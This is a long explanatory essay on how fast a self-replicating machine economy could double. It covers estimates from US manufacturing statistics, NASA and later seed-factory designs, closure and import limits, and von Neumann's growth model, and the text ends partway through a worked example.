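# Self-replicating machine economies: estimating how fast machines could build more machines

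## What it means for machines to build machines

A self-replicating machine economy is a set of mines, power plants, factories and robots that can make more of everything in the set with little or no human work. No such economy exists. People run, repair and supply today's factories, and factory robots do only a small part of the work. The idea interests forecasters because AI may eventually do most of what those people do, and an economy that needs no workers could in principle grow by copying itself. Its growth rate would depend largely on steel, concrete, machine tools and waiting times, and researchers have begun to estimate it from ordinary economic statistics. They usually express it as a doubling time, the time the machine economy takes to double in size.

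### Why more machines are not enough

An economy's capital stock is its machines, buildings and infrastructure. Adding to that stock raises output, but only up to a point. Suppose a machine shop has ten lathes and ten machinists. If the owner buys ten more lathes without hiring more machinists, most of the new ones will stand idle. The extra lathes still help a little, since one person can mind two machines on some jobs and a spare is useful when a lathe breaks down. But each additional lathe adds less output than the last, and past some number the added output is worth less than the lathe's upkeep.

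Countries face the same limit. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that however cheap tools become, "you cannot manufacture new workers". He argues that extra factories today would have nobody to staff them, and that this is why about four-fifths of output goes to consumption and most investment only replaces what has worn out. U.S. manufacturers spent $314.3 billion on structures and equipment in 2022, about 12% of the value they added that year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary*, a survey of business investment. The capital stock of all U.S. private business rose from $33.7 trillion at the end of 2022 to $35.9 trillion at the end of 2024, a little over 3% a year including price changes, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed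 Assets*. These figures don't prove that a shortage of labour limits growth, since people might prefer to consume anyway, but they do show how little of today's output goes into expansion.

If machines can also do the machinists' work, operators become products too, and a firm can order ten of them along with ten lathes. Binder expects the operators to be cheap because a humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, and he supposes a price of $30,000. A robot that worked around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

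All of this assumes AI good enough to control the robot, and Binder grants that current systems are not close to doing everything people can do. He notes that human operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can already do skilled physical work. This is decent evidence about the hardware, but not about when AI will be able to control it.

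For growth to continue without people, the machines must form a closed loop, a set of production processes that makes every input it uses except raw materials and sunlight. A robot factory that buys its motors from a firm with a human workforce has not closed the loop, and in the long run it can grow only as fast as that firm can hire.

### The one-good model

The simplest route to a growth rate is to pretend that the whole loop consists of a single good. Call it capital. It is factory, robot and power plant at once, and all it makes is more of itself. Let K be the amount in place. Each unit of capital yields *a* units of new capital a year, and a share *d* of the stock wears out. The stock therefore grows each year by

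*a*K − *d*K = (*a* − *d*)K,

and its growth rate, the proportional increase per year, is

*g* = *a* − *d*.

At a constant growth rate *g*, the stock multiplies by e^(*gt*) in *t* years, so its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by *g*. At a growth rate of 0.69 per year, the stock doubles every year rather than growing by 69%, because new capital starts to produce more capital before the year is out.

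The machine shop fits the same equation. Its number of machinists is fixed, so *a* falls as *K* rises, and growth from accumulation alone stops once *a* has dropped to *d*. Real economies keep growing because the workforce expands and better techniques let each worker produce more. In a closed loop, every new unit of capital comes with its own operators, so *a* stays constant and growth in the model doesn't slow. The model assumes that *a* is constant, but whether it would remain so as ores get poorer and good sites fill up is an empirical question.

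A machine's payback time is the time it needs to produce as much as it took to build it, which in this model is 1/*a*. The doubling time can be shorter. If a lone factory needs two years to make all the parts of a second factory, and the second produces nothing until it is complete, the stock doubles in two years, exactly the payback time. But a thousand such factories can pool their output to make a new factory every 17 or 18 hours, and if each new factory starts work at once, it adds to the next one. In the limit of continuous reinvestment and no wear, doubling takes only 0.69 of the payback time, though wear would lengthen it. Actual construction lies between these cases, because a large plant takes months or years to build however many suppliers it has.

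### A first estimate from US manufacturing

The simplest published estimate calculates *a* from two numbers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, reports that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be meant in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing at $2,684.5 billion for that year, and a later revision in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series puts it at $2,668.2 billion. The capital figure also looks right in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial copy of the Bureau's accounts, lists $2.8 trillion of capital for makers of non-durable goods alone. Nine of the eleven durable-goods industries add $1.8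 trillion, which leaves a plausible $0.7 trillion for the other two, electronics and electrical equipment.

"Value" here means value added, an industry's output minus the materials and services it buys. Dividing 2.6 by 5.4 gives *a* = 0.48 per year, or a payback time of about 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar interpret this as a doubling time of about two years, which is correct if copies arrive only when complete. If the economy reinvests its output continuously, the same data give a doubling time of about 1.4 years.

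Both figures leave out wear. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first in a series of technical posts behind Binder's article, gives typical rates of 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures, so a mixed stock might lose 5–10% a year. Both figures also count wages as surplus. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Robots will cost something too. The table shows how much these choices matter.

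| Assumption | *a*, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Copies start work only when complete, no wear | 0.48 | 2.1 years |
| Continuous reinvestment, no wear | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| Continuous reinvestment, 5–10% wear a year | 0.48 | 1.6–1.8 years |
| Continuous reinvestment, 5–10% wear, half of value added spent on machine labour | 0.24 | 3.6–4.9 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Robots that pay for themselves in weeks or months would absorb much less than half of value added, and a plant without human shifts could run day and night, which raises *a*. Davidson and Hadshar think that round-the-clock running outweighs the labour cost. They then suppose that very capable AI management could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less. That step seems the weakest. It relies on the gap between average and top performers, but the studies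 of individual workers behind it measure output per worker, and *a* depends on output per machine.

The capital figure pushes the estimate in the other direction, because official "fixed assets" include intellectual property such as software and research, as well as machines and buildings. Of the $33.7 trillion in fixed assets that private business held in 2022, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis counts $20.4 trillion as structures and $8.6 trillion as equipment. The remaining $4.6 trillion is intellectual property. Chemicals, which include drugs, make up more than half of the non-durable manufacturing stock, and a good part of that is presumably research. A machine economy could copy a design at almost no cost, so the physical plant in US manufacturing may pay back somewhat faster than 2.1 years.

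A larger difficulty is that manufacturing buys ore, electricity and buildings from other sectors, which have their own capital stocks and very different payback times. The same division, with capital from CEIC and value added from the Economic Report of the President, gives a payback time of more than four years for mining in 2022 and about five months for construction in 2023. The construction figure is misleading because builders own little equipment when people do so much of the work by hand, and replacing those people with robots would add to the capital. Much of manufacturing's output also consists of goods such as food and medicine rather than capital goods. A better estimate needs a model with many goods that treats the sectors separately and calculates how much of each is needed to build more machines.

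Davidson and Hadshar try a second method, which shows how misleading the payback time of a single machine can be. They take a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers who each earn $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and at twice the average pace. It earns back its price in five months. But that price covers only a share of the factory that made it. If firms normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, a robot population that doubles every year has to pay for its factories in one, and that part of the cost rises tenfold. Very fast construction also costs extra. These corrections raise the estimate from five months to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about a year or less. They rightly put less weight on this method than on the manufacturing ratio, since the effect of the tenfold rise depends on how much of a robot's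 price is factory cost, which they don't specify. The note's wording is less precise than its arithmetic. The main text gives initial doubling times "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years".

### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann developed two parts of the idea separately. His model of an expanding economy (published in English in 1945) gives the fastest rate at which a set of industries can grow when they reinvest everything they make. His theory of self-reproducing automata (presented in a lecture in 1948) deals with the logic a machine needs to build a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces how the second idea turned into an economic proposal. John Kemeny brought it to a wide audience in a 1955 *Scientific American* article. A year later, in the same magazine, the mathematician Edward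 Moore observed that von Neumann's machine, which assembled itself from ready-made parts in a stock room, would have no use except as a demonstration. Moore proposed an "artificial living plant" that would sit on a seashore, take its materials from air, water and sand and its energy from sunlight, and build both its own parts and its own duplicates. Owners would harvest it for materials such as magnesium, as farmers harvest cotton. He calculated that with a reproduction time of one year, a single plant would have more than a billion descendants after 30 years (30 doublings), and he added that they would soon fill the oceans and continents. Moore assumed the one-year reproduction time, which recent work tries to estimate.

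### How far the answers differ

The question is how long a machine economy would take to double its physical output once machines can do all the work it needs. Binder does not try to convert that output into GDP, because the conversion depends on prices, and the prices of machine-made goods would fall steeply as machines made rapidly growing quantities of them.

Published estimates run from about a week to a few years. For today's production methods, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives 1.2 years if the economy reinvests everything, and about 2.2 years under one set of assumptions about consumption. With methods better suited to robots, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shortens the full-reinvestment figure to between four and eight months. Davidson and Hadshar start from about a year and think that very small machines could eventually replicate in days or weeks, by analogy with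 fruit flies and rats. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. Most of this spread comes from different assumptions about the machines' technology, so the estimates conflict less than they seem to.

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, which Binder interprets as an implicit forecast that full automation won't happen. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments and concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because of open questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks.

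An estimate that deserves some trust takes much more work than a two-number calculation. The first step is to list what the loop must make for itself, because leaving anything out makes the estimated growth too fast. Von Neumann's growth model then gives the maximum rate for a loop with many goods, using recipes from national input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Delays, wear, consumption and new methods all change the result. Even a sound figure for a mature machine economy leaves open how to get there from an economy with few robots and many service businesses, such as restaurants, a problem Binder covers separately in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. The next step is to compare the estimate with the limits on energy and materials, the work and parts that machines may be unable to supply, the fastest industrial growth on record and the actual output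 of robot makers. The remaining questions are whether experience would shorten doubling times further and how strong a case remains for an industrial explosion, the hypothesis that automated industry, by building more automated industry, would grow many times faster than any economy so far.

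## Deciding what the loop must make for itself

Engineers have studied for decades what a self-copying factory must contain, mostly for factories on the Moon, where supplying a forgotten part would take another rocket launch. Nobody has built one, but the same accounting of what must be included applies to a machine economy of any size.

### Making the list

To list what the loop must make, a designer can start with a lathe, which needs a cast-iron bed, a steel spindle, bearings, a motor and a controller. The bearings need hardened steel balls and a grinding machine to finish them. The grinding machine needs abrasive wheels, plus its own motor and bearings. Motors and bearings are already on the list, so the designer only has to work out what it takes to make the wheels. A branch of the search ends when it reaches something already on the list or something the loop takes from nature, such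 as ore or sunlight, or when the designer settles for importing the item.

William Bradley, a consultant at NASA Headquarters, applied this test to a machine shop in 1980. His report, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce at length, gives every machine a parts list. The shop can copy itself if it can make every part on every list, including any temporary scaffolding. Bradley concluded that a shop with skilled operators and enough raw material would pass. He then considered replacing the operators with mobile robots, which have parts lists too, and found that the shop could not make computer chips and memory. It would also need outside supplies of power, abrasives, steel stock and either belts or motors.

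It isn't obvious that such a list must end. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, give a condition. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, *r* parts that are not yet on the list. A list that starts with 1,000 parts grows to

1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5 the list ends at 2,000 parts, and with *r* = 0.9 at 10,000. If *r* stays at 1 or more, the list never ends. In practice *r* should fall as the list gets longer, because more of what each new machine needs will already be on it. *r* must eventually reach zero, since the world's industry makes all its own machines from a finite number of kinds of part. Nobody knows how long the list would be by then.

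The system also needs enough capacity to make everything on the list. The NASA team drew up eleven tasks, including mining minerals, machining parts, assembling machines, repair, computer control and energy supply. For each task, the designer asks whether the system can do it at all, do enough of it to make a whole copy, and do it fast enough. A factory with one small furnace might be able to melt every alloy it needs but take ten years to melt the required amount. Filling a gap usually means adding a machine, whose own parts then go on the list, so the designer repeats the check until no new gaps appear. If the system is only too slow, the designer can instead accept a longer replication time, which is the time a system takes to make a complete copy of itself.

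### Closure of what, and in what units

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and work that a replicating system supplies for itself. A factory can have complete closure in one respect and very little in another. Materials closure requires the factory to extract every element it contains from the ground around it. Energy closure requires a power plant that can run everything else and still have enough left over to build the next power plant. Parts closure means shaping the materials into every component, and assembly closure means putting the components together. Information closure means controlling all of this without outside direction. If people on Earth steer every robot in a lunar factory, the factory could be closed in every physical respect and still depend on a great deal of outside human work.

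Freitas and Zachary (1981) put numbers on materials closure for the NASA factory. For each element they calculate an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of machinery:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* its share of the soil and *E* the fraction that the extraction process recovers, which they set at 0.93. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so machinery that is 10% iron needs less than a kilogram of soil per kilogram. But the same soil holds only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If copper makes up just 1% of the machinery, each kilogram needs about 750 kg of soil.

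If the factory extracts all its elements from the same stream of soil, the scarcest one determines how much soil it needs. Freitas and Zachary compared three mixes of elements for the machinery. With the 84 elements that US industry consumed in the 1970s, full closure takes 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product. A simpler mix of 28 elements takes 1,631 kg, and their own 18-element lunar design takes 45 kg. In all three cases, the first 90% of closure takes only 2 to 14 kg. They conclude that it may be cheaper to make 90–95% of the mass on site and ship in the rest. Ore bodies on Earth make the problem much easier than it is with average lunar soil, but it still helps to design around common elements.

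The remainder is usually called "vitamins", small amounts of things that the system needs but cannot make. Freitas and Gilbreath list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely examples. They measure imports as a fraction of the total mass that goes into a copy. The choice of unit makes a large difference. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lists the equipment for a first set of lunar machines, in which electronics make up about 390 kg of 7.7 metric tons, or 5%. Their share by value would be far higher. To use invented prices, a copy might need 59 kg of steel at $1 a kilogram and 1 kg of electronics and other special parts at $500. The special parts would be less than 2% of the mass but almost 90% of the cost of materials. Counting parts would give a different figure again, since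 a machine may contain hundreds of screws and one processor.

The right unit for measuring closure depends on what limits imports. For a lunar factory, the limit is mass. Metzger and colleagues put launch costs at about $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, with four kilograms launched for each one that lands, so importing even a brick would cost at least $40,000 a kilogram. On Earth, transport is cheap, and the limit is the price of the vitamins or how many of them suppliers can make. Most published closure figures come from space studies and use mass, so they overstate closure for a machine economy on Earth.

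Some of them also describe products rather than factories. The NASA study cites earlier work that found 90–96% closure attainable, but in factories that made things other than copies of themselves. The National Space Society describes a space factory that would make about 100,000 tons of components a year for solar power satellites. It would use 4,400 tons of material and parts from Earth, and final assembly would add another 3,400 tons. About 90% of each satellite would therefore come from the Moon, but this doesn't show that the factory could make 90% of itself.

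### Why the last few per cent matter

If a loop imports a share *m* of the value of each new machine and can obtain imports worth *B* a year, it can build new machines worth at most *B*/*m* a year. If *m* is 5%, the limit is 20 times the import budget. Exponential growth requires the amount built each year to keep rising, so it cannot continue once the loop reaches this limit.

Suppose a loop worth $1 billion doubles every year when it has all the imports it needs. Its growth rate is 0.69 per year, so at first it adds $0.69 billion of machines a year and needs only about $35 million of imports. An import budget of $1 billion a year limits new machines to $20 billion a year. The loop reaches that limit after a little under five years, when it is worth $29 billion, and from then on it grows by a fixed $20 billion a year. The next doubling takes 1.4 years, the one after that 2.9 years and the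 next 5.8 years. Wear eventually stops growth. If a tenth of the machines wears out each year, a stock worth $200 billion needs the full $20 billion for replacements.

| Imported share of value | New machines per $1 of imports | Years of yearly doubling before imports run short |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3.33 | 2.3 |
| 10% | $10 | 3.9 |
| 5% | $20 | 4.9 |
| 1% | $100 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 10.5 |

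The last column, which ignores wear, shows that better closure prolongs growth only briefly. Cutting imports from 5% to 1% raises the ceiling fivefold, but a loop that doubles every year grows fivefold in 2.3 years. Still, ten doublings multiply the loop about a thousandfold, so a loop with 99.9% closure could become very large before imports limited its growth.

A fixed budget is a pessimistic assumption, because the loop could sell part of its output to buy more vitamins. Money would then no longer limit growth, but in the long run the loop could still grow only as fast as its suppliers, which rely on human workers. The alternative is to raise closure as the loop grows, as Metzger and colleagues plan for their lunar industry. Its successive generations make 90%, 95%, 99% and finally all of their own electronics, with chips last because they are the hardest to make. If electronics remain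 about 5% of the mass, imported electronics fall from 0.5% to 0.05% of total mass before reaching zero. In a variant of the model where the Moon never makes its own chips, the mass that Earth has to launch rises exponentially, even though chips weigh almost nothing.

The same calculation applies to human attention. If each machine needs an hour of help a week, 1,000 people working 40-hour weeks can look after 40,000 machines. For the loop to keep growing exponentially with the same staff, the help each machine needs has to halve every time the number of machines doubles.

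### Seed factories and their replication times

A seed factory is a small initial installation meant to build copies of itself and then a larger industry. Its replication time is roughly the mass of a copy divided by the mass of finished parts the factory makes in an hour, plus the hours it stands idle. If several steps run at the same time, the slowest one determines the replication time.

Metzger and colleagues describe their first set of machines in enough detail to estimate how long a copy would take. It consists of excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station, and weighs about 7.3 tons without electronics. Each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour and has solar power 70% of the time, so together they average 2.8 kg an hour. Printing an equally good copy would take about three and a half months.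 But the first copies use crude alloys, and Metzger and colleagues assume that a machine has to be 2.5 times as heavy to make up for poor metal, which raises the printing time to about nine months. At four robot-weeks per machine, the robots need roughly half a year for assembly, which they can do while the printers run.

The result depends heavily on printing speed. Commercial printers at the time printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At the lower speed, the nine months becomes nearly four years, and Metzger and colleagues allow for as much as ten years per generation at such speeds. They expect to avoid this delay by printing moulds and casting the parts, which they think could easily reach 1 kg an hour. Printing would then take four or five months, and assembly by three robots would become the slower step.

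Adding printers speeds up replication only to a point, because the factory has to copy the extra printers too. As their number grows, everything else in the set becomes negligible, and the replication time approaches that of a printer alone, which is its mass divided by its average output. The paper gives this as about three months for a 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time, but the division gives almost six months, or about 15 months with the crude alloys.

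In the full model, 41 tons of equipment landed on the Moon could grow to as much as 40,000 tons of machinery with 100,000 robots. On a slower schedule, 12 tons landed over about 20 years would grow to 156 tons with 60 robots. Reducing the share of time with sunlight from 70% to 40% shrinks the final industry more than tenfold, because a small loss in each generation compounds. The paper describes its assessment as very rough, and it is best treated as a test of which assumptions matter most.

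The best-known design is the NASA factory, a 100-ton seed that makes another 100 tons of its own components in a year. Freitas and Zachary explain that 100 tons was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered, and that some equipment could not shrink much further. An acid plant for separating minerals, for example, needs about a ton to work. The figure also lay between a 433-ton design for an interstellar probe and estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that would copy only part of themselves. Freitas and Zachary chose the one-year replication time as a trial value too, then estimated the equipment and power a seed would need to meet it. The year is therefore an assumption, so citing it as evidence for fast replication would be circular. Freitas and Merkle give a replication time of 53.7 years for Freitas's earlier probe, which had about four times the mass.

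The study's growth table is more informative. If each factory builds only its own replica, ten working years produce 512 factories. If all the factories pool their output to finish one replica at a time, the same ten years produce 12,367. The pooled case grows by a factor of 2.72 a year, which is exactly the continuous reinvestment of the one-good model with a one-year payback time, and it doubles every 0.69 years. But the table has two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the long lunar night. The study's text promises about a million tons of output a year after "just 10 years", and by the calendar that would be 20. (Its printed formula for output, 100 × log₂ *N*, is also a slip. The table correctly multiplies the number of factories, *N*, by 100 tons.)

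Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a system for Earth's deserts in 1995. According to Freitas and Merkle, it consists of a large field of solar cells and a colony of specialised robots called auxons, each 10 to 30 cm across and weighing around 20 kg. Some dig up topsoil, some carry it to electric furnaces, and others shape the metals and silicon into parts or assemble them. The robots run on a grid of ceramic track that the colony also makes, and their population doubles every three to six months. The design relies on ten common elements, so the colony never has to sift through tons of soil for rare ones, which would use energy and slow its growth. Freitas and Merkle point out two weaknesses. The furnace process runs at up to 2,300°C and involves hot hydrogen, which leaks easily and can explode in air. Lackner and Wendt also don't specify what the robots, furnaces and chip-making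 plant are made of, so they haven't shown that ten elements are enough, and the doubling time assumes a closed colony, which nobody has yet proved this one to be.

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) propose a less ambitious design, a small spacecraft based on current and near-term technology that could replicate 70% of its mass. The rest would be supplied from outside, so each ton of imported parts would support 3.3 tons of probes. They expect this to be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes. The goal is plausible and would usefully reduce imports, but with a fixed supply of parts, exponential growth would be brief.

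The fastest of these designs is the Autofac, which the engineer Carl Feynman described in 2024. It is a metal shed about a metre on each side that weighs 50 kg and contains robot arms and machine tools a fifth of normal size. An AI in a distant data centre controls it. People feed in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and five weeks later the Autofac has built a second one beside it.

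Feynman reaches five weeks by starting with an ordinary machine shop. He takes the price of all its machines, subtracts the cost of the steel, and treats everything left as wages. This gives about a year of work for one machinist to build another shop, and a professional machinist whom he asked gave a similar answer. He then makes three adjustments. If tools move at the same speed as before but everything is a fifth of the size, each movement takes a fifth of the time. A robot that never sleeps or rests works about four times as many hours as a person. It is also clumsier, so he doubles the time. The result is

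1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year,

or about five weeks. In terms of mass and throughput, shrinking the shop fivefold makes it 125 times lighter but cuts its output by only a factor of 25.

The five-week figure depends on the shrinking, since the same method gives six months without it. Feynman notes that electric motors and the heat-treatment oven do not scale down well. Shrinking doesn't make chips and camera sensors quicker to make either, but the Autofac imports them. The starting figure is also fairly crude. Treating the whole price apart from steel as machinist's wages probably overstates the work, as Feynman says, because the price includes transport, marketing and profit. But it could also miss specialised equipment that does a lot of work with little labour.

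More importantly, the five weeks covers only turning castings and electronics into machines, not building the mines, steel mills and power stations behind them. A steel mill can't be made small enough to fit in the shed, because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible mill would supply 15,000 Autofacs. Every Autofac also draws 3 kW continuously, or more than 2,500 kWh per copy. A fair estimate for the whole loop would have to count the time the Autofacs spend building mills and windmills instead of more Autofacs, which would lengthen the doubling time.

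Imports would become a problem even sooner. About 92% of an Autofac's inputs by weight are steel and 6% are lubricant and cutting fluid, proportions that Feynman scaled from the US economy. The other 2% includes the electronics, copper wire and abrasives. All the parts other than steel come in a kit that weighs about a kilogram. He imagines a thousand Autofacs on Baffin Island after one year and a billion after three, which fits ten doublings a year. The final doubling would require half a billion kits in about five weeks. Some human-staffed industry would have to deliver half a million tons of electronics and other special parts in that time, twice as much as in the previous five weeks.

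| Design | Mass of one copy | Imports | Replication or doubling time | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | None if fully closed; 5–10% by mass may be cheaper | 1 working year (2 calendar years) | Trial value chosen in advance |
| Lackner and Wendt's desert colony | About 20 kg per robot | Full materials closure not shown | 3–6 months | Design estimate for the whole colony |
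| First lunar set of Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tons (first copies heavier) | Electronics, about 5% by mass at first | About 9 months; nearly 4 years with slow printers | Mass divided by printer output |
| Feynman's Autofac | 50 kg | Cast steel, electronics, lubricant, power, control | 5 weeks | Machinist's year, scaled down |

The times in the table get shorter as more of the work is done outside the system, so the table is not a ranking of technologies. For example, the Autofac starts from castings, while the NASA factory starts from soil.

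### What people have built

Von Neumann pointed out that replication becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. The NASA team's example is a robot that produces a working copy of itself just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. How much a physical demonstration shows therefore depends on what the machine started with. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest a series of milestones in which a system first copies itself from finished parts and subassemblies, then does so while also making a useful product. Later it copies itself from feedstock such as metal bars and plates, and eventually from raw materials alone.

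Simple mechanisms that replicate in very special surroundings have existed since the late 1950s. A more recent one is a robot made of LEGO parts by Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian, which Freitas and Merkle describe as experimentally demonstrated. It replicates much faster than its mass would suggest. Freitas and Merkle explain that replication time also depends on how many parts a machine has, how much it must make from unformed material, and how much of its control it can leave to other devices. The LEGO robot has an easy task in all three respects. It belongs at the first milestone, and its speed doesn't show how long a machine would need to make motors and chips.

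RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, makes plastic parts for further RepRaps from feedstock, but people buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer by hand. It therefore has partial closure of parts and no closure of assembly, whereas the LEGO robot assembles copies of itself but makes none of their parts. Combining the two abilities is harder than achieving either alone, because the machine must also include the tools for making its assembler. Factories where robots help assemble robots also buy parts from human-staffed suppliers.

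Machine shops are perhaps the strongest physical evidence. Freitas and Merkle report that hobbyists have built lathes, drill presses and milling machines from simpler tools. Machinists also have established ways to make a more precise tool with a less precise one, so quality need not decline from one copy to the next. This supports Bradley's conclusion that ordinary machine tools can make nearly all the parts of ordinary machine tools. But in every case a skilled person did the planning, clamping, measuring and assembly, and every seed factory on the list needs something that does those jobs.

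### Could the smallest replicator be the whole economy?

An obvious objection to all these designs is that their lists stop too early. A cutting tool needs tungsten or another uncommon metal, which needs a mine, which needs explosives, tyres and trucks. Each of these has specialised suppliers, which have specialised suppliers of their own. Perhaps only the entire industrial economy makes everything it uses. Feynman accepts that this is true at present, which is why the Autofac takes inputs from outside. Freitas and Gilbreath write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and none of the later designs settles the question.

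The usual reply is that today's economy is large because it makes an enormous variety of things, and a replicator can manage with far fewer. Bradley imagined combining the lathe, drill and milling machine into a single general-purpose machine with standard parts and hardened carbon-steel tools. Feynman thinks four sizes of machine screw would be enough for an Autofac. The 18-element lunar design needs about one sixty-sixth as much soil as the 84-element mix used by US industry would. Metzger and colleagues propose starting on the Moon with the equivalent of eighteenth-century machines and working up to modern ones over a few decades, which is easier because the technology has already been invented.

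Simplification shortens the list but makes production less efficient. Manufacturers use carbide cutting tools, plastics and hundreds of alloys because these make production cheaper or faster. A loop without them will need more machine time and more material for the same output. The factor of 2.5 for crude alloys is one estimate of this penalty, and it lengthens the replication time in proportion. Beyond some point, a designer probably can't make the loop both smaller and faster. It would be a mistake to combine the short list from a simple design with the productivity of modern industry.

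This matters most for a seed that has to fit on a rocket or in a shed. A machine economy that grew out of existing industry could keep the long list, including specialised suppliers, and leave out only what machines don't need, such as food and clothing. We would then have to work out how much of each remaining industry the loop needs, and how fast they can all grow together.

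## Calculating the maximum growth rate with von Neumann's model

The maximum growth rate is hard to calculate because industries depend on each other. Power plants need steel and steel mills need power, so their growth rates have to be worked out together. Von Neumann presented a solution at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German in 1937. The English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, appeared in 1945. Economists also call the maximum growth rate the von Neumann growth rate.

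### Recipes, quantities and prices

The model starts from a list of processes, which work like recipes. One process might turn a new lathe, steel and electricity into a batch of spindles and a one-year-old lathe. Von Neumann lists capital goods as both inputs and outputs, and counts a worn lathe as a different good from a new one to account for wear. Every process lasts one period, say a year. Building a power station over three years therefore takes three processes in a row, with the unfinished station as an intermediate good.

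Let A be a table of the inputs to every process and B a table of the outputs, with a row for each process and a column for each good. Given these tables, the unknowns are the intensity *x* at which each process runs, the price *p* of each good, the expansion factor α and the interest factor β. Every intensity grows by a factor of α each period, so α = 1.5 means the whole economy grows by half. A loan of $1 grows to β dollars over the same period.

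The quantities have to satisfy

*x*B ≥ α *x*A.

The left side is the total output of each good, and the right side is what the processes will need as inputs next period, when they run at α times the intensity. If there is more of a good than they need, its price is zero. The prices have to satisfy

B*p* ≤ β A*p*,

which means that no process earns more than the going rate of interest on the cost of its inputs. A process that earns less stays idle. There can be more processes than goods, so the solution also selects the methods. If the list includes a solar farm and a coal plant, the model determines which of them to run.

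### Why growth equals interest

Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists under his assumptions, and that α and β are equal and have only one possible value. To prove existence, he had to generalise a theorem from topology. The equality is easier to show. At equilibrium prices, total output is worth α times the inputs, because every good with a positive price grows by exactly that factor. Output is also worth β times the inputs, because every process in use earns exactly β. So if the output has any value, α must equal β. Similarly, the fortune of an investor who reinvests everything grows at the rate of return she earns.

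The prices also show that no faster growth is possible. At these prices, no process turns a dollar of inputs into more than β dollars of output, so no combination of processes can either. For every good to grow by a factor of more than β, at least one process would have to exceed this limit.

The growth rate equals the interest rate only if all profits are reinvested. Morishima (1960) added consumption to von Neumann's model in *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models*. In the version in HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption*, the growth rate equals the interest rate times the share of profits that the owners save.

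*Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model* (Hamburger, Thompson and Weil, 1966) describes a practical way to find α. The method is to guess a value and calculate the table B − αA, which shows what each process adds to each good after providing for growth by the factor α. The table defines a game in which one player chooses a mix of processes and the other looks for the good in shortest supply. The guess was too low if the first player can guarantee a surplus of every good, and too high if some good always runs short. Halving the range of possible values about 14 times gives α to three significant digits.

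### An example with machines and power

Suppose an economy makes only two goods, according to these invented recipes:

| Output | Machines used up | Power used | Machines in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine a year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 unit of power a year | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

The first two columns of figures are flows, and they include replacements for worn-out machines. The last column is the capital stock that has to be there for production to happen at all. Let *m* be the number of machines made per year and *e* the units of power. Nobody stores power, so its output equals its use:

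*e* = 0.3*m*.

Machines either replace what production uses up or add to the stock, which grows at the rate *g* in both industries:

*m* = 0.2*m* + 0.1*e* + *g*(*m* + 2*e*).

Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing by *m* gives

0.77 = 1.6*g*,

so *g* = 0.48 per year and the economy doubles every 1.44 years. For each machine made per year, 0.77 machines are left over for expansion, and the economy has 1.6 machines in place. (US manufacturing also gave 0.48 in the one-good model, but that is a coincidence.)

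For example, an economy that makes 100 machines a year needs 30 units of power, 100 machines in its machine factories and 60 in its power plants. Production uses up 23 machines a year. Of the other 77, 48 go to the factories and 29 to the power plants, so both stocks grow by 48% a year.

The price equations use the same figures. Set the price of a machine at 1, and let *p* be the price of power and *r* the interest rate. Each price must cover the inputs used up plus interest on the machines in place:

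*p* = 0.1 + 2*r*

1 = 0.2 + 0.3*p* + *r*.

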